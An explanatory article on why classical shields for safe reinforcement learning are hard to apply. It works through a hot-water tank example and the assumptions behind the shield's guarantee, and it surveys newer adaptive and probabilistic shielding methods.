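# Why Classical Shields for Reinforcement Learning Are Hard to Use in Complex Environments

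## What is a shield, and how is the classical kind computed?

A shield is a component that stops a learning agent from taking actions that could lead it to break a stated safety rule. At every step, it either removes unsafe actions from the agent's options or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. The classical kind for reinforcement learning goes back to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), by Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues. An algorithm computes this kind of shield before training, from a finite model of the environment. If the model is right, the agent never breaks the rule during or after training.

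Shields remain rare in practice. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) attribute this to a lack of software that fits the usual training pipelines and to the expertise needed to write the model. Their library addresses much of the software problem. But the shield also depends heavily on a faithful model of the environment, and building one remains, in their words, "a formidable challenge".

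### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the consequences of its actions. At each time step, it observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a numerical reward. The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each action in each state, the probabilities of the next state. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a delivery drone on a grid. If the drone flies north from cell 4A, it reaches cell 4B with probability p, and with probability 1 − p the wind carries it into cell 5B, where there is a building.

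A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The agent knows neither the probabilities nor the rewards at first, so it has to explore by trying actions, some of which will be harmful. A "model-free" agent, the kind that scales to video games and robots, never builds a model of its environment and learns only from the rewards it receives. As Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) point out in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, such an agent has to behave unsafely to learn that the behaviour is unsafe.

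*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested the obvious remedy, a large penalty for every accident, on three Atari games. In each game, the researchers defined some outcome as a catastrophe, such as dying on the first level of Road Runner. With no safeguard, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes per game. In two of the games, the researchers then set the penalty higher than the most an agent could earn in a whole episode. Catastrophes became much less frequent, but the rate did not appear to fall to zero in any game. In Pong, the researchers traced the remaining catastrophes to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old lessons while learning new ones. The agent had to cause new catastrophes now and then to relearn that they were bad.

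Blocking catastrophic actions did partly work. For the first four and a half hours, a person watched every frame and blocked these actions. A classifier trained on those decisions then took over. This brought catastrophes to zero in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where the agent could die in more varied ways, it cut deaths per frame from 0.005 to 0.0001 but did not eliminate them. The researchers estimated that other Atari games would need years of human watching.

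The basic pattern in these 2017 toy experiments still occurs with newer agents. In 2026 Pranger and Könighofer trained agents with a current algorithm on a small grid where slippery tiles lie next to lava. The agent without a shield learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept sliding into the lava throughout training. On a second grid, with a patrolling adversary, it never learned to avoid the adversary, and the number of times it got caught rose steadily.

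Unsafe exploration matters little if the agent learns in a simulator, but perfect simulators are rarely available for robots and self-driving cars. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) gives this as the reason why some agents must learn in the real environment, where free exploration can injure people and damage property. An absolute guarantee of safety is appealing there because a penalty teaches the agent only after it has made a mistake, and a human overseer gets tired and costs money. A component backed by a mathematical proof could do the overseer's job from the first step of training, however badly the agent behaves.

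### From circuits to learning agents

The idea of such a component is older than its use in learning. *Follow the STARs* (2025) traces it to the monitoring of running programs and to supervisory control in engineering, where a high-level controller may disable certain actions of the controllers beneath it. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues introduced the shield in its present form for hardware designs, in *Shield Synthesis* (2015). Many circuit designs are too complex to prove correct, so they proposed leaving the design unchanged and attaching a small circuit that enforces a few critical properties.

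Bloem and colleagues' running example is a traffic light where a highway crosses a farm road. The two roads must never both have green, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must have red for a moment before green switches from one road to the other. The real controller may depend on car sensors, pedestrian buttons, the time of day and the weather, but the shield includes none of these. Their tool produced a shield in a fraction of a second, and after simplification the shield had 5 memory cells and 41 logic gates.

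They set two requirements for a shield that the field still uses: correctness (the combined system always obeys the rules) and minimum interference (the shield changes an output only when it must, and as little as possible). Earlier enforcement methods for software could halt a misbehaving program or delay its actions until they proved harmless. A circuit can do neither because it has to produce an output at every tick. An agent in the physical world has the same constraint, since a moving car can't be paused while a monitor checks its next action.

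The 2015 shield had no model of its environment, so any input could follow any other. That suits a traffic light but would be useless for an agent that controls something with physical inertia. If a half-full water tank could overflow within a second, for example, no controller could be guaranteed to prevent it. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore added a rough model of what the environment can do alongside the rules.

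### Writing down the rule

The paper's running example is a 100-litre hot-water tank, which is simple enough to check by hand. Every second, an agent sets the inflow valve to open or closed. The valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second when open and nothing when closed, while the outflow varies between 0 and 1 litre per second. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds. A heater keeps the water warm, and the agent has to learn to save energy without knowing beforehand how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

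The safety rule takes the form of a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for statements about sequences of events. LTL adds a few operators to ordinary "and", "or" and "not": G for "always", X for "at the next step", F for "eventually" and U for "until". The limits on the water become G(level > 0) and G(level < 100). The wear rule for opening the valve is

G( (close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open) ).

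Under this formula, if the valve is closed now and open one second from now, it must also be open two and three seconds from now. A second formula, with "open" and "closed" swapped, covers closing.

All of these are safety specifications. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definition. A formula is a safety specification if every infinite sequence of events that violates it begins with a finite "bad prefix", after which no continuation can satisfy the formula. For example, a sequence that ends in an overflow is a bad prefix. "The drone eventually reaches its destination" is not a safety specification, because a drone that has not arrived may still do so, however long it has been flying.

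Since bad prefixes are finite, a finite automaton can recognise them for any safety formula. The automaton has finitely many states, reads one event at a time, and enters an error state exactly when the rule has been broken. Each event consists of the agent's action and a label, which holds the safety-relevant facts about the current state, such as "water level above 99". The tank's automaton has six states besides the error state. They record whether the valve is open or closed and how long it has been that way: one second, two seconds, or at least three. Switching the valve too early leads to the error state, and so does any level below 1 or above 99 litres. The model measures water in one-litre bands, so the top and bottom bands count as violations, which leaves a small margin.

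### The abstraction

The model of the environment is called an abstraction, and it is a second finite automaton that reads the same actions and labels. The shield's guarantee holds only if the abstraction allows every sequence the real environment can produce. The abstraction may also allow sequences that never occur in reality.

For the tank, the abstraction has 100 states, one per litre. With the valve open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second and 0 to 1 flow out, so the level stays the same or rises by up to 2 litres. With the valve closed, it stays the same or falls by up to 1. The abstraction leaves out the heater, the energy bill and all probabilities. This is a large part of the method's appeal, because the quantity the agent must learn about can be arbitrarily complicated without affecting the shield's computation.

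### The safety game

The algorithm then combines the two automata into a game between the environment and the agent. Each position in the game pairs a state of the rule automaton with a state of the abstraction. For the tank, a typical position is "valve closed for two seconds, level between 40 and 41 litres". In each round, the environment picks the next label from those the abstraction allows, and then the agent chooses an action. The agent wins if play never reaches the rule automaton's error state.

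The environment might do something that the abstraction rules out, such as raising the level by 5 litres in a second. The construction counts every such play as won by the agent, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the abstraction. Alshiekh and colleagues merge these positions into a single "paradise" state, and the violations into a single error state. The tank game therefore has 602 positions, which are the 600 combinations of 6 valve states and 100 levels, plus the error and paradise states.

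The game treats the environment as an opponent and ignores how likely each of its moves is. If the wind in the MDP has any chance of pushing the drone into the building, even one in a million, the opponent in the game can choose that outcome. A classical shield therefore blocks any action that could later lead to a bad state with positive probability, however small, as *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) explains. A shield that tolerates some risk has to be constructed differently.

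### Working backwards from the accidents

It would not be enough to forbid the last action before an accident. A car that speeds towards a cliff must brake long before the edge, at a point where nothing has gone wrong yet. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, make the same point with a car one metre from a wall, which is safe if parked and lethal at high speed. So the algorithm has to find all positions from which an accident is no longer avoidable. It does this backwards:

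1. Start with the set of unsafe positions, those in which the rule is already broken. Call this set D.
2. Add to D every position in which, whatever the agent does, the environment has some response that leads into D.
3. Repeat the second step until it adds nothing new.

The positions in D are "dangerous". All the others form the winning region, W, from which the agent can stay safe forever whatever the environment does. The procedure must end, because there are finitely many positions and D only grows. It is also fast, as Bloem and colleagues note that standard algorithms for safety games take time proportional to the number of positions plus the number of transitions between them.

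In the drone example from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, cell 4A joins D in the first round. The drone has not hit anything there, but whether it flies north or east, the wind can carry it into the building in 5B. Later rounds add cells from which the wind can force a crash within two steps, then three.

The shield follows directly from W. If the game is in position g and the environment shows label l, the set of allowed actions is

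{ a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W },

where δ(g, l, a) is the position that results. Membership in W already takes account of every label that could come next, so an action is allowed only if play stays in the winning region no matter how the environment responds. From any position in W there is always at least one such action. Otherwise the second step would have moved that position into D.

### The tank in numbers

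The algorithm yields a shield that forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Under the wear rule, opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds of inflow. In the worst case, 2 litres per second come in and nothing goes out, so the level rises by 3 × 2 = 6 litres. The highest acceptable level is 99 litres, so the highest level at which the agent can safely open the valve is 99 − 6 = 93 litres.

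Closing the valve commits the agent to three seconds without inflow, during which up to 3 × 1 = 3 litres can drain away. The level must not fall below 1 litre, so the agent may close the valve only when the level is at least 4 litres.

The backward computation finds this lower limit automatically. The position "level between 1 and 2, valve closed for two seconds" is dangerous because the valve has to stay closed for one more second, in which the level can drop below 1. The next round marks "level between 2 and 3, valve closed for one second" as dangerous too, because the only legal move there leads to the first position. The position one step further back, "level between 3 and 4, valve open for three seconds or more", is not dangerous because the agent can leave the valve open, and the level cannot fall while it is open. This position stays in the winning region, and the shield only removes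 the action "close".

What the shield permits depends on the history of the valve as well as on the water. The same arithmetic gives these limits for a valve that is free to switch:

| Valve setting so far | Keep it for another second | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| Closed for three seconds or more | only at 2 litres or above | open only at 93 litres or below |
| Open for three seconds or more | only at 97 litres or below | close only at 4 litres or above |

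At 95 litres, then, the agent may leave an open valve open for one more second but may not open a closed one. A threshold on the water level alone could not express this. The winning region also depends on the inflow through an open valve never being smaller than the greatest possible outflow. If the outflow could reach 1.5 litres per second, the tank might run dry even with the valve open, and there would be no winning region.

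### Two places to put it

A shield can apply the set of allowed actions at two points in the training loop. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses. A post-shield acts after the agent chooses, and it lets a safe action pass and replaces an unsafe one with an allowed action. Alshiekh and colleagues called these "preemptive" and "post-posed" shielding, and the shorter conference version of their paper, published in 2018, presents only the second. Both use the same solution of the game, which Cano and colleagues describe as its maximally permissive winning strategy, meaning that it allows every action any winning strategy would allow.

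The choice between a pre-shield and a post-shield depends on the learning algorithm. A pre-shield leaves the final decision with the agent, but the algorithm must be able to accept a list of forbidden actions. Several common algorithms have versions that can. A post-shield works with any algorithm, and even with a policy that no longer learns. However, if the agent chooses "open" and the shield executes "close" instead, it is unclear which action should be credited with the reward that follows.

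Alshiekh and colleagues considered two ways to assign reward when the shield replaces an unsafe action. The first punishes the blocked action, so that the agent learns to avoid it. The second credits the blocked action with the reward of its replacement, so the agent never learns that its choice was unsafe. Under either scheme, the final policy may still choose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training. Alshiekh and colleagues also suggested that the agent rank several actions and the shield execute the first safe one. In a 15-by-9 grid world with a moving obstacle, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no punishment found the best route.

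The other experiments were of similar size. A simulated car with a shield never hit a wall, while the unshielded one was still crashing when the simulation ended. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield prevented every violation of two rules about surfacing for oxygen and left the score unchanged. Computing the tank's shield took less than a second. Both shielded and unshielded agents eventually found the best way to run the tank, but the shielded ones found it considerably sooner. A shield can speed up learning because the agent wastes no time on behaviour that ends in failure.

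### What the 2017 paper proved

The first correctness result is that every sequence of events the agent, shield and environment can produce together obeys the specification, and that the shield always has at least one action to offer. Play starts in the winning region; if it does not, no shield exists. From each position in that region, whatever label comes next, some action keeps play in the region, and the shield allows only such actions. The error state of the rule automaton lies outside the region, so play can reach it only if the environment does something that the abstraction excludes. This argument does not depend on how the agent learns or how well, so the guarantee covers early training as well as the finished policy.

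To prove the other property, minimal interference, suppose the shield blocks some action. Because of how the game was solved, we know the environment could respond to that action by forcing a violation while staying within the abstraction. Now consider a second MDP in which all the moves that the abstraction permits are equally likely. It is consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, so it might be the true environment. A violation of a safety specification takes only finitely many steps, and in this MDP every finite sequence that the abstraction permits has a positive probability. If the shield had allowed the action, a violation would therefore have had a positive probability whatever the agent did next, so the shield had to block it.

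Alshiekh and colleagues also showed that learning algorithms keep their convergence guarantees under a shield, provided that the agent can observe the shield's internal state and the shield's rule for choosing replacement actions does not change over time. Under these conditions, the environment and shield together form another MDP, so any algorithm guaranteed to converge on ordinary MDPs also converges on this one.

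The shield is minimally interfering only relative to its abstraction. The proof compares it only with shields that would be correct in every environment the abstraction covers, and a vaguer abstraction covers more environments. If the tank's engineers knew only that the open valve delivers between 1 and 5 litres per second, the limit for opening it would drop from 93 litres to 99 − 3 × 5 = 84. The shield would still be minimally interfering, but it would stop the agent from opening the valve at 90 litres even if the real inflow never exceeded 2 litres per second.

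## What does the guarantee take for granted?

The tank's shield works only for a tank that behaves as its engineers described. Alshiekh and colleagues gathered the conditions for their results into one assumption with three parts:

1. An MDP can describe the environment.
2. Someone has built an abstraction of that MDP.
3. The learner can take the shield's internal state as an input, next to the state of the environment.

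Their definitions add further conditions without comment. The labels must be correct, time must be discrete, and the agent must have a finite set of actions and start inside a non-empty winning region. The specification must also cover everything that matters. Some of these conditions are needed for the safety guarantee, while others are needed only for learning.

### The three stated conditions

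The MDP condition means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, and don't change over time. The safety proof hardly uses this condition. The proof is about sequences of actions and labels, so it covers any environment whose sequences all fit the abstraction, even one that isn't an MDP. The learning algorithm, however, does assume an MDP.

The condition about the shield's internal state also matters for learning. At 95 litres, the shield lets the agent keep an open valve open but does not let it open a closed one. An agent that observed only the water level would see the shield sometimes allow "open" and sometimes block it, with no pattern it could learn. It could learn the pattern if it also observed how long the valve had been in its current setting. Alshiekh and colleagues note that the agent does not need the shield's state if the rule concerns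 only single moments and the latest label already determines the state of the abstraction. A tank with an accurate level gauge and no wear rule would meet both conditions.

The safety guarantee therefore rests mainly on the abstraction, which must include everything that can happen in the real environment. A conservative finite model is enough, and exact dynamics aren't needed. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the abstraction can be finite even if the real MDP has infinitely many states or is only approximately known. The tank's engineers, for example, gave only ranges for the flows.

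*Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a doctoral thesis that tested shields in a driving simulator, gives a more realistic example. Two cars approach an intersection without traffic lights, and the shield must prevent a collision whatever the other driver does. The thesis deliberately models the cars as accelerating faster and braking less well than they really do. The shields prevented a collision in every scenario, but the author concedes that the model "reflects the reality most of the time", while the proof requires it to hold at every step.

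### The unstated conditions

A shield's guarantee depends on the labels it acts on being correct. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a vision system. A shield can keep the agent out of every state labelled "collision", but it cannot ensure that the vision system classifies an object correctly.

Labels also have to arrive on time. In a grid-world experiment in *Towards Responsible AI*, a robot collected treasures while a child chased it. When the child's position reached the shield three steps late, the shield had to keep the robot farther from the child's last known position, and the robot's average score fell from 50.1 to 30.2.

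In the safety game, the environment and the agent take turns, and nothing happens between turns. In the driving experiment, each turn lasted half a second, long enough for a car at the model's top speed of 20 metres per second to travel 10 metres. The model also measured distance in steps of 2 metres and speed in steps of 1 metre per second. The system occasionally entered states for which the shield had no strategy, and the author traced these to rounding errors. No collision followed, and a finer model would make such states rarer. But a correct abstraction would rule them out, so the simulator must have done something that the model excluded.

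The set of actions must be finite because the algorithm checks them one by one. A valve with two settings meets this requirement, but a motor that accepts any torque needs either a short list of representative settings or a different method.

If the agent has no safe action to begin with, no algorithm can compute a shield. The practical solution, according to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, is to lower the safety requirements. The guarantee that some action is always allowed also holds only for the game that the algorithm solved. In another experiment from *Towards Responsible AI*, a car in a parking lot had a separate shield for each nearby pedestrian and could take only actions that all the shields allowed. In principle, one shield might allow only braking and another only accelerating, leaving the car with no allowed action. This never happened in the tests, since hard braking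 is usually safe at low speed.

Finally, a shield enforces only the rules someone has written down. The tank's specification has no rule about temperature, so a shielded agent may let the water go cold. In Seaquest, both rules were about when to surface, so the shield did not protect the submarine from the objects it had to avoid or destroy.

Sometimes nobody can write the full specification in advance. For example, a robot in an unknown place learns where the obstacles are only when they come into view. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) presents a method for this case that does a few minutes of computation beforehand, then takes a few seconds on average at each step to build a shield for the obstacles the robot can see.

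### When the environment leaves the model

As described earlier, the safety game counts every play in which the environment departs from the abstraction as won by the agent. Alshiekh and colleagues wrote this into their definition of the safe positions:

(F × Q_M) ∪ (Q × (Q_M \ F_M)).

Q is the set of states of the rule automaton, and Q_M is the set of states of the abstraction. F contains the states in Q where the rule is still intact, and F_M contains the states in Q_M where the environment has so far behaved as modelled. The part before the union sign covers all positions where the rule is intact. The part after it covers all positions where the environment has departed from the abstraction, even if the rule is broken.

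Alshiekh and colleagues could hardly have counted departures from the environment model as losses for the shield. The opponent could then win any game at once with an impossible move, such as filling the tank in a second, and no shield would ever exist.

The guarantee becomes empty as soon as the model fails. Any departure from the model leads to the "paradise" state, which belongs to the winning region. The formula for allowed actions, { a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W }, then returns every action. A shield that follows the definitions exactly therefore stops filtering at the first event the abstraction excludes, and the correctness proof covers nothing that happens afterwards.

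Suppose the tank's true inflow is 3 litres per second, but the model's maximum is 2. At 93 litres, the shield allows the agent to open the valve. If nothing flows out, the level after one second is 96 litres, although the abstraction allowed at most 95. This is the first sign that the model is wrong, but the wear rule already requires two more seconds of inflow, which bring the level to 99 and then 102 litres in a 100-litre tank. The agent can prevent the overflow only by breaking the wear rule and closing the valve early. With the correct inflow, the shield would have stopped the agent from opening the valve at any level above 99 − 3 × 3 = 90 litres.

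*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) also limits its safety guarantee to environments that meet the shield's assumptions, which it calls "compatible". Engineers can add a fallback for unforeseen situations, such as braking or landing, but the proof does not cover it.

In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) measured how a wrong model affects a trained agent. In their first test, an agent controls a pump in a mine. The pump must run after the water gets high, and it must be off after methane appears, because pumping could then cause an explosion. The researchers assumed in their model that high water and methane never occur together. While that assumption held, an agent with a classical shield had a 100% success rate in training. When they let the two coincide, the success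 rate dropped to zero. No action satisfies both rules in that situation, and this shield let the agent's choice through.

The second test used Seaquest. In the model, the submarine loses one unit of oxygen per step under water. In the evaluation, however, the oxygen began to drain twice as fast once it reached a certain level. The shielded agent had kept to the oxygen rule throughout training, but its success rate fell to zero as well.

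Georgescu and colleagues also built a shield that detects when the environment breaks an assumption, pauses the agent and repairs the specification. The repair succeeded every time in both tests. In the mine, however, it had to weaken the rule that the pump must run after high water, so that the rule applies only when there is no methane. The repaired rules were consistent again, but they could not guarantee what the original rules required.

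### The cost of a cautious model

An engineer who wants to avoid the overflow can assume a higher maximum inflow, r. The highest level at which the shield allows the agent to open the valve is then 99 − 3r:

| Assumed maximum inflow (litres per second) | Highest level at which the agent may open the valve (litres) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 93 |
| 3 | 90 |
| 10 | 69 |
| 20 | 39 |
| 32 | 3 |
| 33 | 0, so never |

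At r = 32, the agent may open the valve only when the tank is nearly empty. At r = 33, it may not open the valve at all, because the level must never fall below 1 litre. The tank eventually runs dry if the valve stays closed and overflows if it stays open, so the winning region is empty and no shield exists for this model. This holds even if the real inflow never exceeds 2 litres per second and the original shield would have worked.

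Real systems face this trade-off long before the winning region disappears. In the driving experiments in *Towards Responsible AI*, the shield always prepared for the worst the other car could do. When the worst did not happen, the shield released control and then often took it back moments later, especially if its information was out of date. The paper concludes that such caution can reduce users' trust and that shields of this kind may not be viable.

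### Is a model unavoidable?

Alshiekh and colleagues called the need for a model the main downside of their approach, but argued that it is unavoidable. If the safe actions depend on the state of the environment, they wrote, there is no way to know without a model which actions to allow.

An absolute guarantee from the first step seems to require prior information about the environment. Two tanks might look identical until someone first opens the valve, though one has an inflow of 2 litres per second and the other 200. The agent has observed nothing that distinguishes them, so only prior information could justify opening the valve.

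Newer methods learn part of the model but still depend on other conditions. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that learns transition probabilities during training. It still assumes that the environment does not change, that its states are known and finite, and that the designers know which states can follow which. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) goes further and learns the dynamics themselves, using statistical models that also estimate their own uncertainty. The shielded agent was perfectly safe in every test environment once these models were properly calibrated, but a classical shield is meant to protect the agent before then as well.

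But the argument shows only that the agent needs some prior information about danger. The 2017 construction requires a complete finite automaton that is ready before training and stays correct at every step. An engineer may well know something about the dangers without being able to supply such an automaton.

### How the first experiments met the conditions

Alshiekh and colleagues could easily meet the conditions in their experiments because each environment was a computer program they could inspect. They used a precise abstraction for the two grid worlds, and they generated the simulated water tank themselves to go with the example they had already modelled.

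The self-driving car needed a coarser model. At each step, the car moved 3 pixels and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees. The shield's only input was which side of the car had a wall less than 60 pixels away. The researchers calculated this from the car's exact position and heading. At its sharpest turn, the car follows a circle with a radius of about 23 pixels, so a warning at 60 pixels leaves enough room to turn away. This crude abstraction sufficed, but it relied on perfect measurements of distance.

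Seaquest came closest to a realistic problem, since the agent had only the images on the screen. But the shield received the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers on board directly from the simulator's state, so it did not have to interpret the images. A robot with a camera has no such source of correct labels.

These experiments fairly tested whether shielding helps or hinders learning, but they could not show how well a shield works when the model or a sensor is faulty. The same limitation applies to the software that Pranger and Könighofer published in 2026. Their library generates the model from a grid world with a single function call, so the user never has to write or inspect it. This saves a good deal of work, but it is possible only because the grid world is itself a program, and a model of a real water tank could not be generated this way.

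### Goals without a deadline

The 2017 construction handles only safety specifications. It does not cover goals such as "the drone eventually reaches its destination", which logicians call liveness properties. A shield against collisions does not ensure that the drone arrives, because a drone that never takes off also satisfies the specification.

One solution is to add a deadline. "The drone must reach the target within 30 minutes" is a safety specification, because a drone that has not reached the target after 30 minutes has definitely broken it. However, the rule automaton then has to count time steps. At one step per second, counting to 30 minutes takes about 1,800 states, which can make the game about 1,800 times larger. If an adversarial wind could hold the drone back for half an hour, no shield exists.

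A shield can also keep the goal achievable and leave the agent to reach it. For example, it can stop the drone from draining its battery before arriving. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains that this is enough for the agent to reach the goal if it regularly tries random actions, because it will then eventually try everything the shield allows.

The shields of Georgescu and colleagues work this way, and the mine example shows the extra assumptions that liveness can require. They wanted high water always to clear eventually, but this was impossible to guarantee, because methane might never go away and the pump could then never run. They also had to assume that, again and again, the mine is free of methane for two steps in a row.

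Forcing an agent towards a goal is harder, because the agent might have got there by itself a moment later. *Follow the STARs* increases the pressure gradually, using a method for agents that choose their actions at random according to learned probabilities. The shield counts how often the agent has passed up a chance to make progress. It adds this count, multiplied by a parameter γ, to the probability of the helpful action, and then rescales all probabilities to sum to 1. It removes any action whose probability drops to a threshold θ or below.

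Suppose an agent has two actions and chooses the helpful one 1% of the time, with γ = 0.1 and θ = 0.1. After 10 missed chances, the probability of the helpful action is (0.01 + 1) / (1 + 1), or about 50%. After 89 missed chances, the other action's probability falls to 0.99 / (1 + 8.9) = 0.1, which equals θ, so that action is removed and the agent has to make progress. A smaller γ gives the agent more time to pursue its own reward.

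This method needs to know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. This requires more than the conservative abstraction that suffices for safety. The researchers call for abstractions that include every danger that might exist but only the ways forward that do exist. They leave this to future work.

### What a shielded agent learns

The proof that learning converges under a shield requires the shield to stay fixed. If the shield learns or repairs itself during training, the learner faces a new MDP after every shield update. The proof then no longer applies, though the agent may still learn well.

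Convergence also does not guarantee a good final policy, since even the best policy under an overcautious shield may be poor. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2025) proves a stronger result for safety filters, which work like post-shields but act directly on the original, often continuous states instead of on a finite abstraction. The theorem applies to a perfect filter, which replaces an action only if the action could take the system out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever.

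A perfect filter never changes a safe policy, and it turns every other policy into a safe one. The agent's best return under the filter therefore equals the best return of any safe policy. For this to hold, the safe set must not be empty, every training episode must start inside it, the environment and the filter must not change, and the rewards must be bounded.

A classical shield has this property only if its abstraction is tight enough. If the engineers overestimate the inflow, the shield may forbid opening the valve at a level where the most economical policy for the real tank would open it. In that case, the agent will never find that policy.

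Oh and colleagues tested their result on a simulated robot car with two tasks and five training runs for each. One filter simulated each proposed action and then a backup controller taking over, to check that the car could still stop. With this filter, there were no violations during training, and the agents earned at least as much reward as agents trained without a filter. A second filter used a neural network's estimate of safety. It reduced violations but did not eliminate them.

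The theorem applies to the learned policy and the filter together, so the filter, like a shield, has to stay on when training ends.

### Choosing a better replacement

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends that, when a post-shield replaces an action, the agent credit the reward to the replacement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly advises training the critic, the part of an agent that estimates future reward, on the executed action and not only on the unsafe proposal.

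Even with correct bookkeeping, the replacement action may be a poor one. In the 2017 construction, it is an arbitrary safe action, fixed in advance. Other shields pick safe actions at random or hand over to a backup controller. All of these methods choose the replacement without regard to its effect on later reward, so a robot that always stops in front of an obstacle may stay there forever.

Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a shield that looks ahead before it chooses. Dyna-Q is a learning algorithm that stores a value for each action in each state, an estimate of the return that will follow. It also keeps a model of the environment and uses it to practise in simulation. At every step, the predictive shield works as follows:

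1. It checks whether the agent's preferred actions are safe for the next N steps. If they are, the agent proceeds as usual.
2. If not, the shield copies the stored values for all states that the agent could reach within N + 1 steps.
3. It simulates moves in this neighbourhood, replaces every unsafe move with a safe one, and updates the copied values accordingly.
4. The agent picks an action using the updated values, usually the best one. The shield checks this action once more before the agent executes it.

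Because of the final check, safety does not depend on the quality of the prediction. A poor prediction can only cost the agent time.

Jin and colleagues trained an agent in a small grid world and then placed new obstacles across its best route. Without a shield, the agent ran into them. With a standard shield that replaced unsafe moves with "stop", it never crashed but never reached the goal. With the predictive shield at N = 1, it found a way around the obstacles without retraining, and its routes were on average 6% longer than the best possible ones. With N = 2, they were 5% longer, but each step took about 50% more computing time.

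In a second grid world, a gate on the best route was closed for the first few steps. The standard shield did slightly better than the predictive one because waiting at the gate was the best plan. If the gate had stayed closed for much longer, the agent would have done better to go around.

The predictive shield still depends on most of the same conditions as the classical one. Jin and colleagues assume that someone supplies a correct safety model and a backup controller. Their proof that the agent's choices become optimal also requires a complete model, a static environment and a shield that looks far enough ahead. Moving obstacles make prediction much harder. An obstacle that moves at most one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, more than half of a 7-by-7 grid. A shield with an absolute guarantee has to treat all 25 as occupied.

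## What happens when the environment's dynamics are not known in advance?

A shield needs a model, which must be learned from data if the dynamics are unknown. An agent that collects this data without a shield can cause the accidents the shield should prevent. In the tank example, the obvious way to measure an unknown inflow is to open the valve, but this may cause an overflow.

How much has to be learned depends on the kind of shield. A classical shield ignores probabilities, so engineers can compute one without data if they know the transition graph, which records which states can follow which. But that shield may be of little use. For example, a robot might move on a grid with bombs, where every move has a 10% chance of slipping in another direction. A run of slips could carry the robot to a bomb from almost any cell, so a classical shield would allow almost no moves. A probabilistic shield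 can work on this grid because it accepts a limited probability of violation, but engineers need to know how likely the slips are to compute it. Most research on shields for unknown environments is therefore about estimating probabilities.

### Why an estimate is not enough

The simplest estimate of a transition probability is the observed frequency of that transition. If an agent takes action a in state s a total of N times and ends up in state s′ k of those times, the estimated probability is k/N. Statisticians call this a point estimate because it is a single number, given without a margin of error.

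Suppose an action causes an accident 5% of the time, and the agent has tried it 10 times. The chance that all 10 tries went well is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If they did, the estimated risk is zero, and a shield built on that estimate treats the action as safe. If the agent then takes the action 100 more times, the chance of at least one accident is 99.4%.

Such errors don't average out over many actions, because computing a shield involves searching for the safest action in each state, and this search favours actions whose risk the data understate. If ten actions each carry this 5% risk and the agent has tried each of them 10 times, about six will look perfectly safe by luck, and the shield will allow them.

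### Bounds on every probability

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing each estimate with an interval. The result is a robust MDP, a model in which each transition probability is known only to lie in a set. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use Clopper-Pearson intervals, a standard method for frequencies. For k occurrences in N samples and an error probability τ, the bounds are:

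- lower bound: 0 if k = 0, otherwise B⁻¹(τ/2; k, N − k + 1)
- upper bound: 1 if k = N, otherwise B⁻¹(1 − τ/2; k + 1, N − k)

Here B⁻¹(q; a, b) is the q-quantile of a beta distribution with parameters a and b. The interval contains the true probability with confidence at least 1 − τ.

The case that matters most for safety is k = 0, in which the bad outcome has never occurred. If its true probability is u, the chance of not seeing it in N samples is (1 − u)ᴺ. The upper bound is the value of u at which this chance drops to τ/2, so

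u = 1 − (τ/2)^(1/N).

For N = 100 and τ = 0.05, this gives 1 − 0.025^0.01, or about 3.6%. So even after 100 samples without an accident, the shield must still account for the possibility that the accident rate is that high.

This confidence applies to one transition, but a model has many, and a single wrong interval can undermine the shield. The union bound, a basic rule of probability, states that the chance of at least one error is no greater than the sum of the individual chances. With ψ transitions, all intervals are correct together with a confidence of at least 1 − ψτ. A 95% confidence in the whole model therefore requires τ = 0.05/ψ. If nobody knows the graph, any state might follow any other, and ψ is the number of states squared times the number of actions. For a grid with 225 cells and 5 actions, that makes 253,125 possible transitions. The upper bounds on an outcome that never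 occurred are then:

| Samples without the outcome | 95% confidence in one transition | 95% confidence in all 253,125 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30.8% | 80.1% |
| 100 | 3.6% | 14.9% |
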